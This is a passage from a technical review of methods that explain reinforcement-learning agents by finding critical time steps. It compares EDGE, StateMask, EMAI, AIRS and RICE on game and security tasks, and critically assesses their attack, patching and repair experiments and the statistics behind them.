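That is a real difference, and the Pong result shows that the ranking carries over to new games. But the attack also suits EDGE's design. With fixed weights, EDGE ranks the steps in the same order for every win, so the attacker loses nothing by reducing 2,000 explanations to one list of step numbers. The other methods rank the steps separately for each episode. If the ball arrives at step 40 in one game and step 60 in another, combining their rankings into one list loses that difference. Some of EDGE's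 advantage may come from the requirement to fix the steps in advance, rather than from explaining individual games better.

Attacking at fixed step numbers also relies on episodes unfolding similarly. Guo and colleagues point out that an agent's games usually start from similar states and follow the same policy, so this is plausible in a simulator. The players and ball in Kick-And-Defend start in random positions, but the attack still worked, perhaps because the kicker reaches the ball at about the same time in each game. An agent whose games varied more in timing would be harder to attack this way. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the attack on the runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass at 10% of the steps, the runner's win rate fell by less than 3 points. Guo and colleagues suggested recording the critical states and attacking whenever the agent enters one, but left that for future work.

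EDGE cannot simply recalculate its ranking during a game, because the episode summary e depends on the last step. *PolicyGuard* (Junfeng Guo and Heng Huang, 2026) adapts EDGE's Gaussian process to detect backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted to make an agent fail. To get around the missing last step, it completes each unfinished game with the later part of an earlier recording. It also replaces EDGE's step weights with the model's uncertainty, which should be higher for behaviour unlike anything in the normal games. Its average detection score (AUROC) across seven games was about 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

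An older rule came close to EDGE in Pong. Guo and colleagues combined the action-preference rule from the 2017 strategically timed attack with their own random moves. This combination cut the win rate by 50.3 points with 10 steps and 62.3 with 30, while EDGE cut it by 61.9 and 65.5. Only the difference at 10 steps was statistically significant. EDGE has the practical advantage of not needing the agent's action probabilities. The team could not apply the older rule in the two robot games because the policies there output an action directly.

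### Storing better moves in a look-up table

The patch uses a similar intervention, but on lost games and in the hope of turning them into wins. Guo and colleagues did not assume that anyone knew the right moves, so they searched for them at random:

1. Collect episodes that the target agent lost, and use the explanation to find five consecutive critical steps in each.
2. Replay each episode ten times, taking random actions at those five steps.
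3. When a replay ends in a win, store the states and the random actions from the five steps in a look-up table.
4. In new games, use the stored action whenever the current state is in the table. Otherwise, let the agent follow its original policy.

States in the robot games are continuous and almost never repeat exactly, so the program counts two states as the same if the sum of the differences between them is below 0.0001.

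The table shows the change in win rate over 500 new games, in percentage points:

| Game | Rudder | Saliency | Attention | Rationale Net | EDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +1.89 | −1.13 | −0.58 | −3.66 | +2.75 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +1.76 | +0.92 | +0.44 | +1.68 | +2.91 |
| Kick-And-Defend | +0.96 | +1.17 | +0.57 | +1.21 | +1.21 |

EDGE's gains are tiny compared with the losses from the attack, and in Kick-And-Defend it only tied with Rationale Net. Three of the Pong patches made the agent worse. Guo and colleagues explain that the same state can occur in games the agent would lose and in games it would win, so a stored action that wins one game may lose a different one. Another problem is that a random move enters the table if its replay ends in a win. With only ten attempts per game, that win may be due more to what happened afterwards than to the move.

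A bigger table did not reliably help. With 20 replays per lost game, EDGE's gains rose to 4.84 points in Pong and 4.02 in Kick-And-Defend. With 30, the Pong gain fell to 0.80, below Rudder's 3.28. Guo and colleagues attribute such declines to new errors outnumbering corrections. In Pong, they also tried using the table with a probability of 0.14, their estimate of how often the agent met a stored state and went on to lose. This reduced the harm from Rationale Net's patch to 1.77 points but cut EDGE's gain to 1.28.

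Gains this small are hard to distinguish from chance. If the games before and after patching were independent and the agent won about half of them, the difference in win rate over three runs of 500 games would have a typical error of about 1.8 percentage points. The three runs agreed more closely than that in the robot games, possibly because the team used the same starting positions before and after patching.

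The saliency result in Pong gives another reason to doubt EDGE's gains. Guo and colleagues write that the saliency method found no successful replays, which left its table empty. An empty table cannot change the agent's moves, yet they report falls of 1.1 to 2.4 points, depending on the replay budget. If the table really was empty, those falls are chance variation, and they are about as large as EDGE's gains in the table above. When Cheng and colleagues later repeated the patch with EDGE's explanations in the two robot games, the win rate did not change at all.

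EDGE does not compare either the patch or the attack with a control that uses randomly chosen steps. Random moves at five arbitrary steps would also turn some lost games into wins, so the experiment does not show how much of the patch's small gain came from choosing critical steps.

Guo and colleagues also tried training the agent's network to imitate the stored corrective moves. This barely worked because the network often forgot what it had previously learned. They suggested changing the reward function to encourage correct actions at critical steps, but did not test the idea.

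### Hiding the opponent at critical steps

The defence protects the runner in You-Shall-Not-Pass from an adversarial blocker, produced with the method from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019). The blocker wins by dropping to the ground in a contorted position, without blocking the runner. The sight of it disrupts the runner's policy so badly that the runner usually falls over.

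When Guo and colleagues explained the victim's games against this opponent, the steps in which the blocker threw itself to the ground had the highest weights in a lost game and much lower weights in a game the victim won. They concluded that the victim might do better if it could not see the blocker at those moments, so they hid the blocker from the victim's observations at the critical steps, without changing the victim's policy.

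The victim's win rate rose by 35.3 points with the steps EDGE identified. With steps from the other methods, it rose by 8.5 points for Rudder, 12.7 for saliency, 25.1 for attention and 25.4 for Rationale Net. EDGE's lead over each was statistically significant. Its gain is by far the largest benefit to an agent in the paper, but the runner didn't need better moves, because it could already run once the defence removed the input that was stopping it.

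The defence may not need critical steps at all. Gleave and colleagues had already hidden the blocker for the whole episode by replacing its position with a fixed, typical starting position. Their victim then won 99% of its games against the adversarial opponent, up from 14%. This 85-point gain is much larger than EDGE's, although the two teams may have used different versions of the opponent.

A permanently blinded runner does worse against ordinary blockers because it cannot see them to avoid them. In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, blinding the victim cut its win rate against a normal opponent from 53% to 22%. Hiding the blocker for only a few steps might avoid much of that loss, which would be the best reason to use an explanation here. But Guo and colleagues tested the partly blinded runner only against the adversarial opponent, so they did not measure how much the defence hurts its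 performance against a normal one.

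## 2023: StateMask learns which actions can be randomised

EDGE learns from recordings which time steps help predict the result, so a step can rank highly even if no other action there would have changed the result. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues, including three of EDGE's four authors, took a more direct approach with StateMask. They trained a second network, the mask network, to replace a target agent's actions with random ones wherever this leaves the agent's return unchanged. The critical states are those where the agent must keep its own action.

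### Masking the moves that do not matter

The target agent's policy stays fixed throughout. At each time step:

1. The agent and the mask network both receive the current state.
2. The agent chooses an action, and the mask network outputs m, which is either 0 or 1.
3. If m = 0, the agent's action takes effect. If m = 1, a random action replaces it.
4. The environment moves to the next state and gives a reward as usual.

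The mask network assigns a probability to each value of m, and the probability of m = 0 serves as the state's importance score.

Training the mask network is a reinforcement learning problem, because the harm from a random move may appear only many steps later. Cheng and colleagues treat the target agent as part of the environment and train the mask network with a modified PPO. In games with several players, they also keep the other players' policies fixed.

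The aim of the training is to minimise the gap between two expected returns:

|η − η₀|

Here η₀ is the original agent's expected return, estimated by averaging its returns over 500 games, and η is the same agent's expected return with the mask network switched on.

A mask network that always outputs 0 would meet this aim perfectly without explaining anything. Cheng and colleagues therefore add a sparsity constraint requiring the average value of m to be at least a constant c. In the training program, this becomes a bonus of w for masking, where w is a small weight.

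However, they set w to 0 in five of their ten games, including both humanoid robot games and StarCraft II. The objective then allows a mask network that never randomises an action. Training probably avoids this outcome because an untrained mask network randomises many actions, and training pushes it to restore the agent's own action only where the random one lowers the reward.

### Why the training needs a surrogate objective

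The absolute value makes |η − η₀| hard to minimise. Training may never converge if it simply compares the two returns after each round and then raises or lowers the masked agent's return to close the gap. An update close to the target can overshoot, and the next can overshoot in the other direction.

Cheng and colleagues wanted a guarantee that the gap would not grow. Suppose that the original agent's expected return is 0.6 and the masked agent's is 0.4. The gap is 0.2, so any new mask with a return between 0.4 and 0.8 is at least as good as the old one. In general, an update is safe if:

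η_old ≤ η_new ≤ 2η₀ − η_old

The team cannot know η_new before the new mask has played, so they estimate it from games played with the old mask. This estimate, L, is a surrogate objective, a quantity that is easy to calculate and stays close to the real one as long as the update is small. An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimisation, supplies a limit on the error:

|η_new − L| ≤ C · KL_max

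KL_max measures the largest difference, in any state, between the probabilities that the old and new masks assign to m. C is a constant.

The problem is now to make L as large as possible without exceeding the top of the safe range, less a small margin δ. A Lagrange multiplier, λ, builds this ceiling into the objective:

L − λ(L − ceiling) = (1 − λ)L + λ · ceiling

λ starts at 0. It rises while L is above the ceiling and falls again, though never below 0, while L is under it. As long as λ is less than 1, training increases the masked agent's return. If λ passes 1, the factor (1 − λ) turns negative and training reduces the return instead. Because λ changes gradually, a single overshoot need not reverse the direction of training, as it would under the simpler rule.

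After adding PPO's limit on the size of each update and the masking bonus, the mask network's training maximises the average of:

sgn(1 − λ) · min(rA, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) · A) + w · P(m = 1)

The ratio r is the new probability of the chosen m divided by its old probability, and A is that choice's estimated advantage. The clip function keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2, and sgn is +1 or −1 depending on the sign of 1 − λ.

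The guarantee is weaker in practice than in theory, because the safe range exists only while the masked agent does no better than the original, and PPO's clipping only approximates the limit on KL_max. Even so, the performance gap between the two agents shrank steadily during training in all ten games.

The team also tried simply maximising the masked agent's return while still rewarding masking, but this worked less well on weak agents. In the board game Breakthrough, masking a half-trained agent this way changed its return by 28.6%, compared with 12.9% for StateMask. Randomising a weak agent's mistakes can improve its results, so the simpler mask tends to treat those mistakes as unimportant, although they are what a developer most needs to find. *RICE* (2024), a repair method, nevertheless went back to plain PPO with a bonus for masking because it is easier to train.

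### Value-max and the lazy gap

Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with EDGE and with two rules based on the agent's own values. The first, value-max, scores a state by its value V(s). They attribute it to the 2018 work on explaining agents to people, but Amir and Amir, like Huang and colleagues, compared Q values across actions. Value-max is closer to the V threshold Kos and Song used in their 2017 attack, and it is an equally poor guide to critical states.

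The second rule is the lazy gap, from Jacq and colleagues:

G(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) under a default policy

If the default policy picks every action equally often, this is the same as Huang and colleagues' measure.

Jacq and colleagues devised the lazy gap for agents that learn when to act. They gave the agent an extra "lazy" action, which lets the default policy choose the current step, and applied a small penalty to every other action. The best strategy is then to take control only where the lazy gap exceeds the penalty. In a small maze with a key, a door and a treasure, an agent trained with a higher penalty took control mainly at the passages between rooms and near the treasure.

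With random moves as the default, an agent in the Atari game Gravitar came close to the score of an ordinary DQN agent while taking control in less than 10% of steps. In Zaxxon, an agent reached 80% of the DQN agent's score while taking control in less than 30% of steps. These results support StateMask's assumption that random moves do little harm in most states. But Jacq and colleagues' agents learned to play with the random moves from the start, whereas StateMask has to find when random moves are harmless for an agent that is already trained.

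Value-max and the lazy gap both need the agent's value estimates. Cheng and colleagues timed the methods in four games where the agents had no Q function. They had to approximate one, which made the lazy gap much slower to calculate than StateMask.

### What the masks picked out in ten games

The ten games ranged from simple control tasks to StarCraft II:

- In CartPole and Pendulum, the agent keeps a pole or a pendulum upright.
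- Pong, You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend are the three games from the EDGE experiments.
- StarCraft II is a strategy game in which the player gathers resources and builds an army.
- Connect 4, Tic-Tac-Toe and Breakthrough are board games in which both players see everything.
- DouDizhu is a Chinese card game with hidden hands, in which one player, the landlord, faces two others who cooperate.

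The masked agent's return differed from the original's by 5.2% on average, with errors ranging from 0 in CartPole to 15% in DouDizhu. A small error alone does not show that a mask is good, since masking nothing gives an error of 0. The importance scores must also identify states where random actions do harm. StateMask scored best in all ten games on the fidelity test, which randomises actions over the stretch of steps that a method ranks highest. This is partly expected because StateMask, unlike the other methods, trains on the same intervention that the test applies.

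The moments StateMask highlighted mostly make sense to someone who knows the games. In Kick-And-Defend, it gave the highest scores to the moment of the shot and low scores to the steps after the ball left the kicker's foot. In a Connect 4 win, it highlighted the opening move in the centre column and the last two moves. In StarCraft II, it ranked the opening build steps high and the final steps low. By then the enemy army was gone, and the agent's units would destroy the remaining buildings automatically.

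Cheng and colleagues also showed 41 people videos of Kick-And-Defend with critical steps highlighted by StateMask, EDGE, value-max or the lazy gap, and asked which explanation best matched their intuition. Of the participants, 71% chose StateMask for a near-optimal agent and 59% chose it for a weaker one, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Four fifths of the participants already knew something about explainable reinforcement learning. The study measured only which explanation people preferred. Amir and Amir ran a stronger test of whether an explanation helps, because their participants had to use the summaries to pick the better agent.

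### Attacks with small and large budgets

Like EDGE's attack, this one forces random actions at the steps an explanation ranks highest. Cheng and colleagues set the attack budget at 10%, 20% or 30% of the steps and measured the victim's results over 500 games, repeated three times.

The table shows the change in the victim's win rate, in percentage points, at a budget of 10% and then at 30%:

| Game | EDGE | Value-max | Lazy gap | StateMask |
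|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0, −71.1 | −0.4, −70.1 | −36.2, −62.6 | −84.9, −86.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −2.6, −11.7 | −14.8, −61.9 | −28.9, −61.9 | −35.9, −61.9 |
| Kick-And-Defend | −10.5, −37.3 | −24.6, −74.3 | −28.3, −73.6 | −28.4, −74.1 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0, −97.0 | −77.3, −97.0 | −72.0, −97.0 | −83.0, −97.0 |
| Connect 4 | −33.3, −76.2 | −26.3, −82.7 | −22.6, −69.8 | −35.4, −85.5 |
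| Tic-Tac-Toe | −0.3, −19.5 | −8.1, −25.1 | −4.4, −13.9 | −17.2, −42.9 |
| Breakthrough | −6.5, −26.3 | −18.0, −42.7 | −18.9, −36.0 | −88.7, −98.3 |
| DouDizhu | −0.3, −11.3 | −18.6, −28.1 | −25.2, −32.7 | −29.9, −34.5 |

CartPole and Pendulum have no winner, so the team measured the loss of reward. With a 10% budget, StateMask's attack reduced the CartPole agent's reward by 128 points out of a possible 500, and the attack using EDGE, the next best method, reduced it by 79. In Pendulum, StateMask's attack lowered the reward by 571 points and value-max's lowered it by 256.

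The effect of timing is clearest in Pong. The agent normally won about 91% of its points, and random moves at the 10% of steps chosen by StateMask cut that to about 6%. The same number of random moves at steps chosen by value-max made almost no difference. V is highest when the agent has almost won the point, so value-max probably chose steps where moving the paddle no longer mattered. At 30%, value-max also reached the steps that did matter, and the agent's win rate fell by 70 percentage points.

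The EDGE experiments left open whether any set of random moves would have tripped the runner. In the new You-Shall-Not-Pass experiment, the runner lost 2.6 points with one set of random moves and 35.9 with another set of the same size. The attacker's choice of steps therefore matters in this game, at least with a small budget.

The choice of method matters less as the budget grows. At 20%, the runner already lost 61.7 points under StateMask's attack, compared with 55.1 under value-max and 50.6 under the lazy gap. At 30%, it lost 61.9 under all three, presumably because it had almost no wins left to lose. In StarCraft II, all four methods reached −97.0 at 30%, with no variation between the three repetitions. The paper's supplement describes StateMask's attack as the most powerful at every budget, but by 30% its lead has disappeared in these two games, and in Kick-And-Defend value-max is ahead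 by a fraction of a point.

The pattern is different in some board games. In Breakthrough, StateMask led the next best method by 70 points at a 10% budget and still by 56 at 30%. In Tic-Tac-Toe, its lead grew from 9 points to 18. Random moves in a board game do not add up as they do for a running robot, which loses its balance after enough of them. An attacker may be able to spoil many unimportant moves without making the agent lose, so a larger budget does not make up for a poor ranking. The Tic-Tac-Toe figures need some caution because the first player makes at most five moves, so a 10% budget is less than one move per game and the result depends on how the attack rounds it.

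EDGE did much worse in You-Shall-Not-Pass than it had in its own paper, where the runner lost 35.1 points when EDGE attacked 15% of the steps. In the new experiment, the runner lost only 6.9 points even when EDGE attacked 20%. In Pong, the old and new results are almost the same.

Cheng and colleagues do not explain the difference. They argue that EDGE's statistical model works poorly on long episodes, but that would have affected the original experiment too. One guess is that the results differ because they took the absolute value of each importance score, which could move steps with large negative weights to the top of EDGE's ranking. Another guess is that EDGE's training data or settings differed between the experiments. Whatever the cause, an attack that relies on fixed step numbers seems sensitive to details of the set-up. StateMask does not need fixed step numbers because it can score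 each state as it occurs.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a control with random timing. The weakest rankings give a rough idea of what badly timed random moves do, but a poor ranking can be worse than chance, as value-max in Pong almost certainly was. Random timing would probably fall somewhere between the best and worst methods, but the experiment does not show where. The differences in StarCraft II at 10% are also uncertain, because the results of EDGE and the lazy gap varied by about 14 points between repetitions.

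The attacker also has to train the mask network in advance. Cheng and colleagues trained it for 20 million steps in each of the robot games and 80 million in StarCraft II, and it could override the agent's actions throughout.

### Fine-tuning from the critical stretch

EDGE's patch stored successful random moves in a look-up table. Cheng and colleagues retrained the agent instead:

1. Use an explanation to find the most critical unbroken stretch of steps in each recorded episode.
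2. Replay the episode up to the start of that stretch.
3. Let the agent play on from there to the end of the game, and use the results to fine-tune its policy.

This patch changes the agent's network rather than overriding its output, so what the agent learns can carry over to similar states. Nobody has to know the correct move, but the method requires a simulator that can return to a chosen point in an episode.

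The team left out CartPole, Breakthrough and StarCraft II because the agents there were already close to optimal. The table shows the gains in win rate for six of the other seven games, in percentage points:

| Game | EDGE | Value-max | Lazy gap | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | +1.13 | +0.53 | +1.47 | +1.87 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | +0.07 | +1.07 | +0.12 | +2.42 |
| Connect 4 | +2.00 | +1.47 | +1.33 | +2.40 |
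| DouDizhu | 0.00 | +0.13 | +0.20 | +0.47 |
| Kick-And-Defend | +1.03 | +0.70 | +0.97 | +1.37 |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | +0.03 | +0.23 | +0.20 | +2.47 |

In Pendulum, the seventh game, StateMask's patch added 4.3 points of reward to a return of about −144.

StateMask gave the largest gain in every game, but the gains were only two to twelve extra wins in 500 games. When Cheng and colleagues used the same explanations to attack 10% of the steps, the victims lost between 17 and 85 points in these six games. Partly trained agents gained much more from the patch.

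The reported results vary surprisingly little between the three repetitions. In Pong, the standard deviation was 0.12 percentage points, or less than one game out of 500. The win rate of an agent that wins about 91% of the time would typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points between independent sets of 500 games. The repetitions were therefore probably not independent, perhaps because they used the same starting positions and random numbers. If so, their close agreement does not show that the gains would hold in a new set of games.

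This experiment also lacks a random control. In Connect 4, retraining with any of the four explanations improved results by 1.3 to 2.4 points, so much of the benefit may have come from the training itself. The evidence that StateMask's choice of states matters is stronger in You-Shall-Not-Pass and Tic-Tac-Toe, where retraining from the stretches chosen by EDGE achieved almost nothing.

Cheng and colleagues also tried EDGE's look-up-table patch in the two robot games. With EDGE's own explanations, the win rate changed by 0.00 points in both games, so the small gains in the original paper did not replicate. In Kick-And-Defend, the table didn't help with the other three explanations either. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, it raised the win rate by 0.25 points with StateMask or the lazy gap and by 0.75 with value-max.

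They suggest that the quality of the stored moves strongly affects the result. A simpler explanation for a change of exactly zero in every repetition may be that the table was never used. States in the robot games are lists of 380 continuous numbers, and the patched agent follows the table only when the current state almost exactly matches a stored one. If no state ever matched, the agent would have played as before, and the same starting conditions would have led to the same results. This is an inference, but it fits the small variation in the other patching experiments.

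Retraining only around critical stretches also risks overfitting, in which an agent improves in the situations it has practised but not in others. Cheng and colleagues say the open problems include how efficient the fine-tuning is and how well the retrained agents generalise.

The StateMask paper describes two limits of its explanations. Random actions may be too dangerous where mistakes have real consequences, so a developer would need a simulator to train the mask network. The method can also miss critical states whose effects cancel out. If a random move at one step makes a win less likely and a random move at another makes it more likely, masking both may leave the return unchanged, in which case the method won't identify either step as critical.

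### Extensions to teams of agents

StateMask ranks the time steps of one agent. In a team, an attacker or developer may also want to know which member matters most at a given moment. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) extends masking to this question with a method called EMAI. It gives every team member its own masking agent and trains the masking agents together, so that training can account for moves that matter only in combination. The objective again rewards masking while keeping the team's return close to its original level.

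Their evaluation includes the random control missing from StateMask's. At each step, they randomised the action of the team member that a method ranked highest and compared the change in reward with the effect of randomising a member chosen by chance:

RRD = |R_e − R_o| / |R_r − R_o|

R_o is the team's normal reward, R_e is its reward when the explanation is used to choose the member, and R_r is its reward when the member is chosen at random. A method that does no better than random choice scores 1.

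Chen and colleagues tested EMAI, StateMask and two other methods in seven tasks from StarCraft, football and particle navigation. EMAI scored highest in all of them. In the largest task, a battle in which 27 agents face 30 enemies, the other methods scored close to 1, the level expected from chance, or below it. Chen and colleagues trained a separate mask for each agent and compared the scores across the team, which StateMask was not built for, so the result does not show that StateMask picks time steps no better than chance. It does show why a random control is necessary, since a ranking can look sensible and still do no better than chance.

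The attack added noise to the observations of the highest-ranked member at each step. In the 27-agent battle, this lowered the team's reward by 1.41 points with EMAI's rankings and 0.48 with StateMask's. The patch stored actions from high-reward episodes and reused them when the highest-ranked member received a similar observation. This raised the reward by 1.11 points with EMAI and 0.89 with StateMask. In another StarCraft task, EMAI's patch raised the reward by 0.75 points, while its attack lowered it by only 0.68.

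So patches sometimes achieve at least as much as attacks. But the comparison is uneven, because the noise only sometimes causes a bad move, while the patch can supply a proven good one. The patching results were also unreliable in one of the two football tasks and one of the navigation tasks, where EMAI's average gain was smaller than its standard deviation. Neither the attack nor the patch had a random control, although Chen and colleagues had used one in their fidelity test.

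*MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025) lets several agents share what they learn about critical states. Each agent plays in its own copy of the environment and regularly shares which states it has already examined, so that the others can explore elsewhere. The agents train their policies and mask networks at the same time, which makes the explanation part of the training, whereas StateMask explains an agent that has already been trained.

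In Connect 4, Pong, DouDizhu and a driving simulator, taking random actions at the critical steps chosen by MAGIC-MASK reduced the reward by 15% to 16%, compared with about 12% for those chosen by StateMask. Maliha and Hougen explain that a larger drop means a better choice of steps. They then describe MAGIC-MASK's degradation as the smallest, but their table shows that it is the largest.

Other figures in the table look doubtful. It lists Connect 4 rewards of 37.6, 36.2, 24.8 and 35.8 for the four older methods, although a win normally counts as 1. These are exactly the percentage-point gains in win rate that Cheng and colleagues reported after patching a half-trained Connect 4 agent. MAGIC-MASK's Pong reward of 22.5 is also higher than the 21 points at which a standard Atari game ends. The reported improvement over StateMask is therefore weak evidence that sharing critical states helps,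 and Maliha and Hougen did not test whether sharing them leads to better attacks or patches.

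## 2023 to 2026: repairing agents by restarting training from critical states

The StateMask patch restarted an agent's training from the most important stretch of an episode, but well-trained agents won only a few more games in 500 afterwards. Later methods mixed these restarts with normal games, and some were more selective about which states to restart from. Several of these experiments also include a control that restarts from random states, to measure how much of a repair is due to the choice of states.

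### AIRS explains one episode at a time

In *AIRS*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) developed a method for explaining agents in security and safety work at the level of individual states. The agents drove a simulated car, mined cryptocurrency with a dishonest strategy, altered malware to get past a detector, or moved through a simulated company network. Yu, Guo and colleagues objected that EDGE's fixed weights describe a whole collection of episodes, but a developer usually wants to know what went wrong in a single episode.

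AIRS also learns to predict the final reward from recordings. A recurrent network reads the states and produces a vector x for each step. One small network turns this vector into a number g(x), another turns it into a weight θ(x), and the prediction is:

r = θ(x₁)g(x₁) + θ(x₂)g(x₂) + … + θ(x_T)g(x_T) + b

A step's weight depends on what has happened so far in the episode, so the same step can matter a lot in one episode and hardly at all in another. A penalty during training keeps the explanations of similar episodes similar. AIRS also ignores steps that correlate only weakly with the final reward across all episodes. It needs the agent's observations and final rewards, but not its network weights or Q values.

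Yu and colleagues' fidelity test for AIRS included a random control, which the tests of EDGE and StateMask lacked. It used the ratio that Chen and colleagues later applied to teams, in which a score of 1 means that a method chooses steps no better than chance. AIRS scored highest in every application when the test randomised a single step or 5% of an episode. When the test randomised six steps in the mining task, or 30% of a driving episode, every method scored below 1, which is worse than chance. Yu and colleagues suggest that these tasks cannot tolerate a long run of random actions, wherever it occurs.

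Yu and colleagues tried two kinds of repair. In the driving task, they retrained the agent only on the steps that AIRS ranked highest. Over 500 episodes, its success rate rose from 80% to 100% and its average reward from 278.9 to 298.9. This gain was far larger than that of any well-trained agent in the StateMask experiments, but they did not compare it with the gain from ordinary extra training or from retraining on random steps.

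In the mining task, Yu and colleagues patched the agent by hand. In each of the five states that AIRS selected most often, they replaced the agent's action with a different random one and measured the average change in reward. The replacement raised the reward in two states, by 0.187 and 0.271, and lowered it in the other three, by up to 0.443. Patching both of the states where it helped raised the reward by 0.301. AIRS had narrowed the search to five states, but the researchers still needed trial and error to find which of them required a different action. They note that this kind of search becomes hard when there are many possible actions or the actions are continuous.

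In Microsoft's network simulator CyberBattleSim, AIRS also highlighted a step after which the agent kept attacking machines it already controlled. Yu and colleagues traced this behavior to two errors in the simulator's reward function, which patching the policy would not have fixed. Microsoft acknowledged the errors.

### How RICE restarts training

In their survey, Cheng and colleagues also describe repair methods in which a person identifies a bad decision and demonstrates a better one. Zelei Cheng and other members of the StateMask team wanted an automatic method for agents whose training has stalled, and presented *RICE* at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. They thought StateMask's patch had two weaknesses. Starting only from critical states gives the agent too narrow a range of experience, and ordinary fine-tuning may not move a stalled agent away from the behavior it is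 stuck in.

RICE first simplifies the mask network. StateMask minimises the gap between the masked agent's return η and the original return η₀, which requires a surrogate objective and a multiplier. RICE assumes that in every state a random action is, on average, no better than the agent's own behaviour:

E[A(s, random action)] ≤ 0 for every state s

Under this assumption, randomising actions can only lower the return. The mask network can therefore maximise η, which raises the masked agent's return towards the original agent's. Ordinary PPO trains the network on the task's reward plus a bonus for masking, R + αm, where α is a small weight and m is 1 whenever a random action replaces the agent's. This took 16.8% less time on average than StateMask's training, with similar fidelity scores.

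The assumption is least reliable in the states that most need repair, because a random action may well be better than a systematic mistake. A random action was better in two of the five mining states that Yu and colleagues patched. The StateMask team had already found that a simpler mask like this one tends to overlook a weak agent's mistakes.

The repair itself is a loop:

1. With probability p, the original agent plays an episode, the mask network identifies its most critical state, and the simulator resets to that state. Otherwise, the episode begins at a normal start.
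2. The agent under repair plays on from there.
3. The agent receives the task's reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.
4. PPO updates the policy to increase the combined reward, and the loop starts again.

The bonus comes from random network distillation, which uses two networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change. The second, f̂, learns to reproduce the first one's output for the states the agent visits. It predicts well for familiar states and badly for new ones, so its error is a measure of novelty:

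R′ = R + λ‖f(s′) − f̂(s′)‖²

Here s′ is the new state and λ sets the size of the bonus. As the agent becomes familiar with more of the environment, the error shrinks and the total reward again comes mainly from the task itself.

### What the bound guarantees

*RICE* includes an upper limit on how far the repaired agent can fall short of the best possible one:

V*(ρ) − V′(ρ) ≤ O( ε/(1 − γ)² · maxₛ d*(s)/d̂(s) )

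V*(ρ) and V′(ρ) are the expected returns of the best policy and the repaired policy from the normal starts ρ. ε is an upper limit on the average gain the repaired agent could still make by choosing a better single action in the states it trains on. The last factor compares how often the best policy visits a state, d*(s), with how often the mask network's selection favours it, d̂(s), and takes the worst case over all states. So the repaired agent will be close to the best one if its training has converged and its restarts cover the states that the best policy would visit.

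The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so even with perfect coverage and ε = 0.01, the bound allows a shortfall of about 100. It therefore rules out nothing in a game that the agent wins or loses by one point. The bound is useful only for comparing ways of choosing restart states, and that comparison depends on two assumptions about coverage.

The first is that the trained agent already visits every state that the best policy visits, at least occasionally:

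d*(s)/d(s) ≤ C for every state s

Here d(s) is how often the trained agent visits the state, and C is a constant. A mask network can only rank states that occur in the agent's own episodes, so it cannot restart the agent from a new state. The RICE paper tests a case that breaks this assumption, Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. After a million training steps, the agent still often got stuck where it started. RICE then did no better than random network distillation alone, since no state in the agent's episodes was worth returning to.

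The second assumption is that a policy with a higher return always covers the best policy's states at least as well as one with a lower return. *RICE* supports this with a two-state problem, but larger problems offer easy counterexamples. Suppose a maze has an easy exit on the left worth 1 point and a difficult one on the right worth 10. One agent always goes left and earns 1. Another goes right half the time, reaches the exit there in 1% of those attempts, and earns 0.55 on average. The first agent has the higher return, but it never enters the part of the maze that the best policy uses.

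The argument also requires the states the mask network chooses to resemble those that a better policy than the original would visit. The proof weights each pair of state and action by how much better the action is than average. But the mask network takes only the state as input, and if the weights depend on the state alone, the formula in the proof gives back the original policy. The proof avoids this by treating the mask network as if it implicitly took the action into account.

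The complete bound contains a factor of 1/β, where β is the share of restarts from critical states. For a fixed ε, the bound is lowest when β = 1 and every episode starts from a critical state. That setting did badly in the experiments, so the support for mixing critical states with other starting states is empirical rather than theoretical.

### Results on eight tasks

Four of the tasks involved controlling simulated bodies in MuJoCo. The others were the mining strategy, driving a car in heavy traffic, malware mutation and CAGE Challenge 2, a competition in which an agent defends a simulated network. The target agent in the last task used the competition's winning design.

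The table shows the average final reward, or the percentage of successes for malware mutation. "PPO" means continued training at a lower learning rate. In jump-start reinforcement learning (JSRL), the old agent plays the start of each episode and the learner plays the rest. "Critical only" is StateMask's patch with RICE's explanations. "RICE, random" keeps the mixed starts and the exploration bonus but resets to randomly chosen states from the agent's episodes, so it is a proper control for the choice of states.

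| Task | Before | PPO | JSRL | Critical only | RICE, random | RICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3559.44 | 3638.75 | 3635.08 | 3652.06 | 3648.98 | 3663.91 |
| Walker2d | 3768.79 | 3965.63 | 3963.57 | 3966.96 | 3969.64 | 3982.79 |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.23 | −3.45 | −3.11 | −2.66 |
| HalfCheetah | 2024.09 | 2133.31 | 2128.04 | 2085.28 | 2132.01 | 2138.89 |
| Selfish mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 14.88 | 14.53 | 15.09 | 16.56 |
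| Cyber defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −22.97 | −26.98 | −25.94 | −20.02 |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.26 | 7.62 | 11.72 | 17.03 |
| Malware mutation | 42.20 | 49.33 | 43.10 | 50.13 | 48.60 | 57.53 |

RICE had the best result in every task. To find out how much of that is due to the explanation, we can express the other gains as a share of RICE's:

| Task | PPO | RICE with random states |
|---|---|---|
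| Hopper | 76% | 86% |
| Walker2d | 92% | 94% |
| Reacher | 88% | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 95% | 94% |
| Selfish mining | 26% | 33% |
| Cyber defence | 2% | Worse than before |
| Driving | 46% | 21% |
| Malware mutation | 47% | 42% |

In the four MuJoCo tasks, the explanation contributed little. Restarting from random states gave at least 86% of RICE's gain, and continued PPO training without resets gave nearly as much or slightly more. Most of the improvement came from additional training of any kind. In Hopper, RICE and its random version differed by about 15 points, less than the standard deviation of either result.

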